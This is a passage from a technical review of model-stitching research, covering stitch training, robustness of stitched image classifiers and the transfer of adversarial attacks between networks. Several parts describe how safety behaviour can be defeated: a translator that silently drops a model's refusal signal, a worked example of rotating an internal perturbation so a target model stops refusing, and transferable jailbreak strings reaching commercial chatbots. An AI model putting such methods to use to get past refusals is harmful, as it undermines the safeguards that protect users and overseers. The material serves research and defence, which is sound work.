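which is low when at least one class gets a high score. They first trained the detector to classify native activations. They then adjusted it so that activations from CIFAR-like pictures had energies below about −25, and activations from unrelated pictures had energies above about −7. The detectors never trained on stitched activations.

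The AUROC measures separation as the probability that a random stitched activation has a higher energy than a random native one. A value of 0.5 means the detector cannot tell them apart, and 1 means complete separation. With task-loss matching, most pairs of layers had values close to 1, although the stitched networks were usually almost as accurate as the target model. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Training sometimes drove the activations off-distribution even when the stitch joined a layer to itself and so started as the identity.

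Direct matching, by contrast, produced accurate stitched networks only when the detector classified their activations as native, and accuracy was low otherwise. Balogh and Jelasity also ruled out the resizing needed between layers with different grids as the cause of the task-loss result. They built a ResNet whose grid never changes size, and task-loss stitches between its distant layers still gave accurate results from off-distribution activations.

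The study covers only image classifiers, and it used the detectors only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it measured only accuracy and found that five passes over the training data were enough to make distant ViT layers stitch well. The researchers say it is still unclear how the problem depends on task difficulty and model size.

### Why an affine map is enough

It may seem odd that a matrix and an offset can do this, particularly when the stitch starts from a perfect solution. A small example shows why. Suppose the target model calls a picture a cat if the first coordinate u of its vector is positive and a dog if it is negative. Native cats are at (1, 1) and native dogs at (−1, −1). If we stitch this model to itself, the identity has zero error under direct matching. The usual task loss for a cat is

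ℓ = log(1 + e^(−u))

which is 0.31 at u = 1. A stitch that multiplies u by 5 lowers it to 0.007. Training on the task loss therefore moves the stitch away from the identity, although accuracy was already 100% and can't improve. A cat now arrives at (5, 1), where the target model has never had a native vector. Nothing in the loss constrains the second coordinate either, so the stitch could turn (1, 1) into (5, −40) at no cost.

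This explains stitches that start in the right place. Stitching distant layers also requires the source vectors of each class to lie close together, as they typically do in a classifier's late layers. An affine map can send ten points in general position to any ten destinations if the space has at least nine dimensions. The last blocks of a ResNet-18 have 512 channels, so a stitch between them has 262,656 parameters. It can send each class to a place that the rest of the target model classifies correctly, whether or not native vectors ever go there. Early layers scatter the pictures of a class widely, and no affine map can gather them, which fits the one-sided pattern that Hernandez and colleagues found.

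In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested the role of clusters using source vectors that contained no image information. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to each to make 6,000 samples. With a linear stitch, a digit classifier given these samples could match or exceed its normal accuracy. On a network trained on ImageNet, the same approach reached 97% to 100% accuracy at the last four of six stitching positions, but less than 5% at the first two. Accuracy dropped when they raised the noise until the clusters overlapped.

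In another experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the stitch with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 should come out as an 8. This also produced high accuracy, especially in later layers. A stitched network can therefore score well even when the stitch sends every input to the wrong native region.

In another experiment, one network had learned to recognize plain colored squares and another had learned to recognize gray digits, so the two relied on different cues. A stitch from the first to the second sorted the colored squares with 100% accuracy at every position, although the squares contain no digits. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to the fact that ordinary stitching doesn't account for which input changes each model ignores.

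Some of the more striking results show less than they seem to. A stitch from an ImageNet network into a birdsong classifier, placed just before the classifier's final linear layer, sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 78% on birdsong. But training a linear map at that position is much the same as training a new linear classifier for the photographs. Accuracy was 76% with the stitch one position earlier and 15% with it at the first position.

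### Directions the source model ignores

The examples so far concern freedom on the target side. Grant shows that a stitch also has freedom on the source side. We can rotate the axes of the source representation so that one coordinate, f, affects the source model's output and another, e, does not. A linear stitch then computes the coordinate that matters to the target model as

u = x₁f + x₂e

and the task loss does nothing to keep x₂ at zero. If e happens to help with the task, the stitch can use it. A well-performing stitched network is therefore weak evidence that the two models solve the task in the same way.

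Model Alignment Search is meant to prevent this. It fits one rotation per model, instead of one map per pair of models, to gather everything that affects behavior into a few coordinates. It then swaps only those coordinates between vectors. Training includes swaps in both directions between models and swaps between two inputs to the same model. The swaps within a model push its rotation to separate the coordinates that affect that model's behavior from those that don't.

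In the counting networks, this two-way alignment needed about four dimensions to work well, while the one-way stitch worked with two. The difference suggests that the stitch left out something the networks use. These were small networks counting up to 20 objects, and Grant notes that the method doesn't guarantee complete removal of irrelevant activity. In a trial on 1.5-billion-parameter language models, models fine-tuned to be toxic aligned better with one another than with nontoxic ones, which is some sign that the method can detect differences in behavior.

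### Maps in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make a more general argument for testing both directions. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0 and I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

Here I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information about Y that Z₂ adds once Z₁ is known. The first equation means that Z₁ already contains everything Z₂ could contribute to the task, and the second means the reverse. If the target model makes the best possible use of its own representation, a perfect stitch from Z₁ to Z₂ exists exactly when the first equation holds, whether or not the second does.

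Within a single network, for example, the layers between an earlier and a later representation already map the first to the second, but a map back will usually fail because the network has discarded information along the way. For real stitches, Almudévar and Ortega replace ordinary information with usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of maps can extract. Two representations can therefore be equivalent for more flexible maps but not for linear ones. Almudévar and Ortega's practical score divides the accuracy of each stitched network by that of its target model and takes the lower ratio.

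They applied this to 58 image networks, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. The two directions often gave quite different results. They also measured how well each representation could reconstruct the other. When reconstruction was nearly perfect, the stitched networks almost always kept more than 95% of the target model's accuracy, but many pairs kept that much accuracy even when reconstruction was poor. The comparisons covered only networks trained on labeled images and didn't include transformers.

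Testing both directions is a clear improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem that Balogh and Jelasity found. Two working maps show that each representation contains the information the task needs, but not that either map produces vectors that resemble the target model's own. For example, Smith and colleagues stitched together a model that relied on color and one that relied on digit shape. On pictures where color and digit always agree, stitches in both directions beat the target model at some layers.

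### What a failed stitch shows

A failed stitch is in some ways more informative than a successful one. A stitch can't add information about the input that the source vector lacks. If even the best stitch of a given type does badly, the source either has lost something the task needs or holds it in a form that this type of stitch can't pass on in a usable way. Balogh and Jelasity therefore still recommend task-loss matching for gathering evidence that two representations are not functionally similar.

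It is hard to know whether a stitch is the best one possible, because training may have gone badly, as Smith and colleagues point out about their own failures. The format of the stitch's output can also cause losses. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) stitches networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions, and passes on a single vector where the target model normally receives a whole sequence. Networks stitched to themselves in this way kept between 29% and 99% of their performance, depending on the depth. Without that control, one could easily mistake the worst of these losses for a difference between two models.

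A study of large image models contains a clear example of bad training. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, stitched DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, to SigLIP2, which learned from pictures with text. Both have 24 layers. The stitching layer was a small nonlinear network, and the task was to classify satellite images. They trained it on the task loss from three different starting points, with these accuracies in percent:

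| Stitched after layer | Random start | Start from direct matching | Start from final-feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.1 | 33.1 | 51.7 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| 10 | 52.6 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| 14 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| 18 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 72.0 |
| 22 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

The 25.1% and 51.7% results come from the same models with the same kind of stitch, so most of the failure at 25.1% was due to training rather than incompatible early layers.

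Final-feature matching trains the stitch so that the target model's last features match those from a native run. Mai and colleagues introduced it because direct matching at early layers left a tiny error at the stitch that the 20 or so remaining layers could magnify, and the final features ended up much further from the native ones. Matching the final features kept the error small both at the stitch and in the final features.

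### Stitches as working parts

Engineers who combine networks may not care whether the vectors passed between them resemble the receiving network's own. Mai and colleagues found that a stitched network could do better than either of its parts. As controls, they stitched each network to itself with the same extra layer. With the stitch after layer 22, the two controls scored 69% and 70% on the satellite images, and the two mixed networks scored 72%. But on pictures of aircraft, two of six mixed networks scored slightly below the better control, and CLIP was a poor source for stronger target models.

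Their stitches also worked on images other than those they were fitted on. Mai and colleagues fitted some of them to 1.1 million general pictures, using only final-feature matching, and then trained a simple classifier on top for each task. Compared with stitches fitted directly to each task's images, these scored about one percentage point lower on satellite images and as well or better on photographs of animal species. Broad calibration data can therefore produce a reusable stitch, at least for ordinary classification tasks.

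One use of stitching is to save computation in systems that run pictures through two image models before passing them to a language model. Mai and colleagues had the two image models share early layers but kept their late layers separate. This gave 84% of the benefit of running two models with 39% more computation than a single image model, and 45% of the benefit with 4.3% more.

*Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* (Traft, 2026) goes further and joins very low layers to very high ones, including across architectures. With nonlinear adapters, the lower layers of a ResNet-50 joined to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, came close to the original networks' accuracy on ImageNet. Such an adapter probably performs some of the computation of the layers it replaces. That would be a flaw if stitching were used to measure similarity, but it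 doesn't matter if the goal is a working classifier. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) similarly uses stitches to improve ensembles of models trained on separate data, and warns that a poorly trained stitch can easily disrupt a network.

### Unfamiliar does not mean exploitable

The main consequence for security is that a translator can score well on a task and still be unsafe. Suppose the source and target models represent each request in the same way, as a pair (a, b). The target model uses a to sort requests into sports and cooking, and it refuses a request when b is above 0.5. If a translator turns every (a, b) into (a, 0), the target model still sorts every request correctly but never refuses one.

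Adding harmful requests to the calibration data would fix this under direct matching, much as it did for Armstrong's group. It would change nothing under task-loss matching, because the loss depends only on the topic, so the task would have to reward correct refusals.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task carries over to any coarser version of it, such as naming the group an object belongs to. The reverse doesn't hold, so a translator that preserves the topic of a request in tests may still lose distinctions within that topic. A small direct-matching error doesn't guarantee a good translation either, since later layers can magnify the error.

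A translator with off-distribution output isn't necessarily easy to attack. The stitched activations in these experiments mostly led to correct answers, and the inputs were ordinary test data, not altered to cause errors. In the cat example, the stitch that multiplies u by 5 produces very unfamiliar vectors, but an attacker must still push the source model's first coordinate from 1 to below 0 to change the answer from cat to dog, just as without the stitch. This is because the stitch multiplies both the distance to the boundary and the effect of every change to the source vector by 5.

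A stitch that relies on directions the source model ignores could be more dangerous. Suppose the target model's answer depends on the sign of u = f + 2e, where only f affects the source model's own answer. An input with f = 1 and e = 0 gives u = 1. If an attacker can lower e to −0.6 without changing f, u becomes −0.2 and the target model's answer flips, but the source model's does not. This attack works on real inputs only if someone can change e without changing f.

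## 2022–2025: stitching robust networks to ordinary ones

The stitches described so far were tested only on ordinary images. Some image classifiers are specially trained to resist adversarial inputs. From 2022 on, researchers examined whether these classifiers share more of their internal features than other classifiers do, and whether a stitched network is still resistant when only its first or second half comes from one of them.

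### Adversarial training

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is right on more than 90% of test pictures, but on almost none once an attacker may change every color value slightly. The first figure is its clean accuracy and the second its robust accuracy. The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as

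min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x a picture, y its label, L the loss and S the set of changes the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, each color value can usually change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network on the altered pictures. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry's group approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves the picture back within the limit if necessary. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against this attack. Later methods do better, but robust networks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures.

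### Ears, tails and toucans

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) gave a reason to expect robust networks to fit together well. Its argument starts from a flaw in CKA and similar measures, which can rate two networks as similar even though they use different features. Jones (2022) explains the flaw in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*. Suppose one network recognizes cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most cat pictures show both, so the two networks respond to the same pictures and CKA rates them as similar.

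To address this, they built pictures that contain only the features one network uses. They took a picture of a cat and a picture from another class, such as a toucan, and altered the toucan picture until the network gave both nearly the same vector in the layer before the classifier. Ideally, doing this with the tail network gives the toucan a cat's tail, and the ear network doesn't respond to the change.

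Nine ImageNet architectures had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary pictures and much less on these inverted ones. But similarity between architectures rose with robustness, and Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend toward a universal set of representations. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed much the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They found that adversarially trained networks of different designs largely ignore the same changes to a picture, while a robust network and an ordinary one overlap less in what they ignore.

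Neither result shows whether a stitched network would withstand an attack. Jones's group stitched robust networks, but only at the layer before the classifier, and did not measure robust accuracy.

### Every combination of halves

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, ran the missing attacks. Their main experiments used four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with these accuracies in percent:

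| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust 1 | 84.6 | 56.7 |
| Robust 2 | 80.2 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary 1 | 90.7 | 0 |
| Ordinary 2 | 93.7 | 0 |

They joined pairs of these networks at corresponding layers with an affine stitch that minimized

(1 − α) · L(F(x), y) + α · max over δ in S of L(F(x + δ), y)

where F is the stitched network. With α = 0, this is ordinary task-loss matching on clean pictures. With α = 1, the stitch learns only from adversarial pictures, which the attack builds against the stitched network itself, and α = 0.5 weights the two equally.

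Balogh and Jelasity plotted the stitched networks' accuracies without listing exact values. The curves show this pattern, where "early" and "late" refer to the position of the stitch:

| First half, second half | Clean pictures only (α = 0) | Equal mix (α = 0.5) | Adversarial pictures only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, robust | Clean accuracy kept or improved; robust accuracy lost if early | Both kept | Both kept |
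| Ordinary, robust | Clean accuracy kept; robust accuracy gone after the first few layers | Some robust accuracy if very early; from the middle on, only clean accuracy | Some robust accuracy if very early; from the middle on, collapse |
| Robust, ordinary | Clean accuracy kept; robust accuracy kept only if late | Early, clean accuracy partly recovered; late, both kept | Early, collapse; late, robust accuracy kept but clean accuracy lower |
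| Ordinary, ordinary | Not reported | Late, clean accuracy recovered; robust accuracy near zero | Collapse |

Most combinations of robust and ordinary networks fail under attack, although the networks look fully compatible when judged by clean accuracy alone. The results were similar for three other residual architectures and for other small-image datasets. One exception was Wide ResNet, where two robust halves kept more of their robustness with a stitch fitted on clean images.

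### How a stitch loses robustness

Even when a robust network was stitched to itself, fitting the stitch on clean pictures greatly reduced robust accuracy, while raising clean accuracy at almost every position. An identity matrix would have left the network unchanged, but starting the fitting from the identity made little difference. The two halves were fully compatible, so the fitting must have caused the loss of robustness.

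Suppose, for example, that the source model represents a cat by r = 1 and n = 0.2, and a dog by r = −1 and n = −0.2. An attacker who alters the pixels can shift r by 0.3 and n by 1. The robust network classifies a picture as a cat when u = r is positive. Attacking a cat picture lowers u from 1 to 0.7, so the network still classifies it as a cat.

A stitch could change this to u = r + 2n. For a clean picture of a cat, u is then 1.4 and the loss log(1 + e^(−u)) drops from 0.31 to 0.22, so fitting on clean pictures favors the change. Under attack, r falls to 0.7 and n to −0.8, which makes u = −0.9, and the network classifies the cat as a dog. The loss under attack is 0.40 without n and 1.24 with it, so adversarial fitting, which compares these losses, does not give n this weight.

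If an ordinary first half supplies only n, the best the stitch can compute is u = c·n. The attack changes u from 0.2c to −0.8c, which flips the answer whatever the value of c. A stitch can therefore keep or discard robust features, but it can't recover them from a vector that lacks them. In the experiments, an ordinary first half seems to have kept some robust features only through the first few layers.

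### Why late stitches survive

The first part of a robust network worked with the last part of an ordinary one when the two were stitched together at a late layer. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this is because the representations of images in each class already form clusters at that depth, so the remaining layers do much the same job in every classifier.

They tested this by stitching networks trained on CIFAR-10 to networks trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Both tasks have ten classes but otherwise little in common. The last layers were still interchangeable, provided the stitch was trained on the first network's task. Smith's group later showed that clusters can make a stitch succeed without any deeper similarity, so the interchangeability is weak evidence that the two networks process pictures alike. It does support the narrower claim that the last few layers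 contribute little to robustness.

Experiments without a second network support the same conclusion. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) replaced the last layers of robust networks with new ones trained on ordinary pictures. Robust accuracy held up when they replaced only the final layers but dropped suddenly when they replaced more. They also froze a robust CIFAR-100 network and gave it a new last layer for CIFAR-10, also trained on ordinary pictures. It reached 17.7% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for a frozen ordinary network with a new last layer and 45.8% for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

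However, retraining even the last layer alone can reduce robustness. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022), retraining only the linear classifier of a robust network on natural images raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by a larger amount. The paper's explanation matches the example with r and n, in that the frozen features differ in robustness and the result depends on which combination the classifier selects.

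### Why adversarial fitting can collapse

When the second half came from an ordinary network and the stitch was at an early layer, fitting the stitch on adversarial pictures alone produced a network that put most pictures into a single class. This is a sensible way to limit the loss, because a stitch that ignores its input and leads to a probability of 1/10 for each of the ten classes has a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 on every picture, attacked or not.

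Suppose the best useful stitch gives the correct class a probability of 90% on clean pictures and 2% under attack, for losses of 0.11 and 3.91. With α = 1, its training loss is 3.91, so the constant output has the lower loss. With α = 0.5, its training loss is the average, 2.01, so the useful stitch has the lower loss, although it has no robustness. Balogh and Jelasity saw this second outcome when they stitched two ordinary networks at late layers.

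A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right 10% of the time, even under attack. A robust accuracy near 10% can therefore come from a network that has stopped classifying, so one also has to check clean accuracy.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, confirmed that stitches fitted to labels or to the target model's output gain apparent robustness this way at the expense of clean accuracy. Their alternative, FuLA, minimizes

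average over layers l of ‖t̂ₗ(x) − tₗ(x)‖ / ‖tₗ(x)‖

where tₗ(x) is the target model's native vector at layer l and t̂ₗ(x) is the vector at the same layer of the stitched network. The layers run from the stitch to the last one before the classifier. Direct matching uses only the first of these terms. FuLA leaves out the class scores, so a stitch gains nothing by reaching the right class with unfamiliar vectors. A constant output does badly too, because the native vectors differ from picture to picture. In tests with adversarial fitting, FuLA and direct matching mostly gave accuracies that changed smoothly from those of one network to those of the other as the stitch moved.

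### Invariance-aware stitching

A stitch trained with FuLA on ordinary pictures could still turn the tail network's "tail" into the ear network's "ears" and match the native vectors well, because tails and ears nearly always appear together. A 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, therefore also changes the calibration data.

For each training picture x, the method starts from random noise and adjusts it until the source model's representation at the stitching layer is almost exactly the same as for x. Both models then receive this new input, x′, and the stitch learns to reproduce the target model's own response to it. If x shows a cat and the source model is the tail network, x′ has a tail but may not have ears. The stitch then learns to map a tail vector to "no ears" and fails on ordinary cats, which exposes the difference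 between the models. Training the stitch to match the label would not expose this difference, because the label of x′ is still "cat".

Athanasiadis and colleagues measured how well the stitched network's class probabilities agreed with the target model's. By this measure, robust and ordinary networks were less similar than standard stitching had indicated. Pairs of robust networks agreed most, which standard stitching had not shown. The pattern held for convolutional networks and vision transformers, on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet.

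The inverted inputs suggest why robust pairs do best. Tiny pixel changes can completely alter an ordinary network's representation, so an x′ that it classifies as a cat may still be noise to any other network. Such changes have little effect on a robust network, so the noise must be given larger features, which another robust network is likely to recognize.

Matching the target model's output still gave erratic results in convolutional networks when the second half was ordinary and the stitch was trained only on adversarial images. Results were stable in the small vision transformer, so the collapse also depends on the architecture. Athanasiadis and colleagues caution that there is no ground truth for similarity to check any of these methods against.

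### Are robust networks universal?

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) ran a broader test of the claim by Jones's group that robust networks converge. On ordinary pictures, the networks agreed less in their predictions as robustness rose, even though convergence should make predictions more alike.

Lower accuracy could explain part of this, since networks that make more errors have more ways to disagree. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, for example, fell from 76% to 63% at the highest level of robustness. Klabunde's group calculated that much higher agreement was still possible at these accuracies, so lower accuracy may have contributed to the disagreement but did not make it unavoidable.

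They also compared representations using CKA and three other measures. On the full ImageNet collection, all four rose with robustness, as Jones's group had found. On a 100-class subset and on CIFAR-10, only one measure showed a significant trend. The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker than the subset's because three of the seven most robust CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of about 60% or less. On inverted pictures, similarity rose with robustness in all three collections.

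The disagreement in predictions seems to arise mostly in the last layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the classifiers of robust ImageNet networks with new linear ones trained on ordinary images, the networks' predictions agreed more often than before, and more often than those of ordinary networks. The new classifiers were less accurate on clean images and lost some robustness.

These results are compatible with those for invariance-aware stitching. A stitched network shares its last layers with the target model it is compared with, so differences between two classifiers don't affect the comparison. Robust networks seem to rely on more similar features, which should make their halves easier to join, but two of them can still classify the same image differently.

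### Which half decides

A stitched network is usefully robust only if the robust network does most of the processing. Once an ordinary network has processed a picture through more than its first few layers, neither a robust second half nor adversarial fitting restores useful robustness. An ordinary second half also destroys the robustness of a robust first half, unless the stitch comes late.

Stitching together even two copies of the same robust network can remove the robustness. Fitting the stitch on adversarial inputs largely prevents this when both halves are robust, but it has not made a network stitched from two ordinary halves robust. Engineers usually fit translators on ordinary inputs, which corresponds to α = 0. If other translators behave like these stitches, joining two robust models would not guarantee a robust system.

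The robust accuracies of the stitched networks were measured with white-box attacks that alter the input, using gradients passed through both halves of the network and the stitch. Balogh and Jelasity used a shortened version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, as did Athanasiadis's group. The shortened version has two gradient attacks of 20 steps each, one that raises the usual loss and one that reduces the correct class's lead over the others. On five complete networks, the full version lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.7 to 3.8 points, so the robust accuracies reported for stitched networks are probably slightly too high.

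Balogh and Jelasity did not directly alter the vectors at the stitch or tamper with the calibration pictures. They also did not test whether an adversarial picture built against one of the original networks would fool the stitched one, which matters if an attacker can obtain the original networks but not the stitch.

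## 2013–2026: when attacks cross from one model to another

In a transfer attack, an attacker builds the attack on one network and uses it on another. Such attacks have worked on image classifiers since researchers began studying adversarial inputs. Changes to a network's internal vectors transfer much less often, because two networks rarely use the same axes. A translator converts one network's axes into another's, so it may carry these changes across.

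### From digits to chatbots

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to a picture x that makes a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

They could find such a change for every picture they tried, and it was often too small to see. They then gave the altered pictures to other networks. In one experiment they split the MNIST training digits into two halves. Networks A and B had different layer sizes and learned from one half, while network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. On test digits altered to fool A, the networks made these errors, in percent:

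| Change to the digits | A | B (other layer sizes, same data) | C (same layer sizes, other data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06 per pixel) | 100 | 26 | 6 |
| The same change, enlarged to 0.1 per pixel | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Random noise of 0.1 per pixel | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The smallest change that fools network A moves a digit just across A's decision boundary. Other networks have slightly different boundaries, so the attack has to go further in the same direction to fool them too. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

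Later work extended this to models that the attacker knows little about. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes experiments by Papernot and colleagues in which altered inputs transferred even between different kinds of model, such as neural networks and decision trees. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, without knowing its models or training data. They altered pictures so that their own networks gave a chosen wrong label. Clarifai then returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the pictures built on one network and 76% of those built on several networks at once. It returned a label close to the chosen one for only 18% of the pictures built on several networks.

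Attacks also transfer between language models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests when added to them. The same strings worked on proprietary models, including ChatGPT and Claude.

### Why altered inputs transfer

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that starts from a linear classifier. Its output for a picture x is w · x, with one weight per pixel. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the most effective change adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the output then moves by

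ε · m · n

For an image of a digit with 784 pixels, ε = 0.25 and weights of size 0.1, the output moves by 19.6 when every pixel change pushes it in the same direction. If the signs of the changes were random, their contributions would mostly cancel and the output would typically move by about 0.7.

The same arithmetic explains why attacks transfer between models. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first classifier's for only 60% of the pixels. An attack built on the first classifier moves the second one's output by (0.6 − 0.4) × 19.6, or about 3.9, still far more than random noise does. Goodfellow and his coauthors proposed that deep networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, so the directions they are sensitive to overlap.

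Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linear behavior explains transfer by building attacks on a deep network and giving them to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong class 85% of the time. A model designed to be less linear agreed with the deep network in 54% of such cases. The researchers concluded that linear behavior accounts for a good part of transfer, but not all of it. In another test, they attacked one member of a group of twelve networks, and the group's combined answer was wrong for 88% of the pictures. Attacking all twelve together raised this only to 91%.

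*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly how networks' outputs change along the line from an ordinary picture to its adversarial version. The output bent along the way, and it bent more often in the attack direction than in random directions. This rules out the simplest version of the linear explanation, in which the output changes in a straight line. But an output can bend many times and still rise steadily, and transfer requires only that two networks respond to the same direction.

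*Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) gives another explanation for transfer, a geometric one in which an attack can succeed along many independent directions. The more of these a network has, the more likely it is that some also fool another network. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also lists an explanation based on non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label on ordinary pictures but that tiny changes can reverse, like n in the previous section's cat-and-dog example. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones.

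These explanations are compatible, and all of them assume that the two networks respond to the input in similar ways, which isn't guaranteed. The 2017 survey mentions a counterexample by Tramèr and colleagues, who concluded that transfer may not be an inherent property of neural networks. Transfer also depends on how the target network was trained. When Goodfellow's group made adversarial examples using an ordinary network and tested them on an adversarially trained one, the error rate was 20%. Examples made using the adversarially trained network produced a 41% error rate on the ordinary one.

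### The same function with different axes

All the attacks described so far change the input. In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues studied attacks that change a network's internal vectors instead. They wanted to explain why image attacks had failed to transfer between vision-language models, which convert a picture into vectors for a language model.

Their argument uses the two networks from the first section that compute the same function with different axes. One has the representation φ(x) and the readout w (the weights of its last layer), and the other has Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the second network computes

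(Qᵀw) · Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ)

This is exactly what the first network computes, so the attack does the same harm to both.

If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the output of the first network changes by w · δ. The second network computes

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · Qδ

so its output changes by w · Qδ. The two changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which means that both networks have the same readout. The networks agree on every input, but an internal attack on one can be useless against the other.

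Gupta's group measured this with the transfer ratio R, the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first. For a given length, the most harmful δ points along w. The ratio is then

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw if Q preserves lengths. If Q is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions, Qw points in a random direction. R is then zero on average and negative half the time, in which case the attack pushes the second network slightly the wrong way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

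E|R| = Γ(H/2) / (√π · Γ((H+1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πH))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With H = 4096, a common width for language models, this is about 0.012. So roughly 1.2% of the harm carries over, and half the time with the wrong sign.

The paper also proves that the probability of |R| being at least t is at most 2·exp(−(H−1)t²/2). For H = 4096 and t = 0.1, that is less than three in a billion. The paper's formulas show that the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the paper describes the harm as falling this way too. The average harm falls in inverse proportion to the square root of H, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

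This is similar to the earlier example of the two pixel classifiers, except that their weights agreed more often than chance because both had learned from the same kind of pictures. With a random Q, the readouts agree only by chance, so an attack on one network is little better than random noise against the other. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than random rotations.

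### What a translator changes

In this model, an attacker who knows Q can make the internal attack work again by adding Q⁻¹δ to the second network's representation in place of δ:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + Q⁻¹δ) = w · φ(x) + w · δ

The perturbation now does its full harm to the second network. If Q is orthogonal, Q⁻¹δ is also the same length as δ. Other matrices can change the perturbation's length. For example, if the second network stores one property at ten times the scale, the perturbation has to be ten times larger along that axis, but the network's own values are also ten times larger there.

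The request from earlier sections is an example of this. The source model represents it as (1, 0.5). Suppose that model refuses when the second coordinate is above 0.3. The target model represents the request as (−0.5, 1) and refuses because the first coordinate is below −0.3. Adding (0, −0.5) to the source's vector gives (1, 0), and the source model answers. Adding the same perturbation to the target's vector gives (−0.5, 0.5), and the target still refuses. But rotating the perturbation by 90 degrees gives (0.5, 0), and adding that to the target's vector gives (0, 1), so the target no longer refuses.

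If a translator already connects the two models, an attacker who can alter the source model's vectors doesn't have to convert the perturbation δ. The attacker adds δ to φ(x), and the translator turns φ(x) + δ into Q⁻¹φ(x) + Q⁻¹δ.

A fitted translator only approximates Q⁻¹, and it can lose a perturbation in the same way that it loses information about the input. The matrix that ignored b in the first section would turn (0, −0.5) into (0, 0), so the perturbation would have no effect. This does not protect the target, because the same matrix also removes the property that makes the target refuse.

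### Image classifiers and soft prompts

Gupta's group tested the first half of this argument, in which nobody supplies a translation. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the random seed. They then took 20 pictures of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. Some runs perturbed the pixels, and others perturbed the vectors at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. The group attacked one, three, five or seven networks at a time and then tested the perturbation on other networks.

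Pixel perturbations worked about as well or slightly worse on the other networks. Perturbations of internal vectors were equally effective on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others. Perturbations at layer 1 sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because representations have diverged less at that depth. The perturbations could change each value by 0.25 to 1.0, compared with the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 images. Larger perturbations affected the attacked networks more but did not transfer better.

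Attacking more networks at once didn't help either. A possible reason, under the linear model, is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, one vector can point partly along seven unrelated readouts and still be nearly perpendicular to an eighth.

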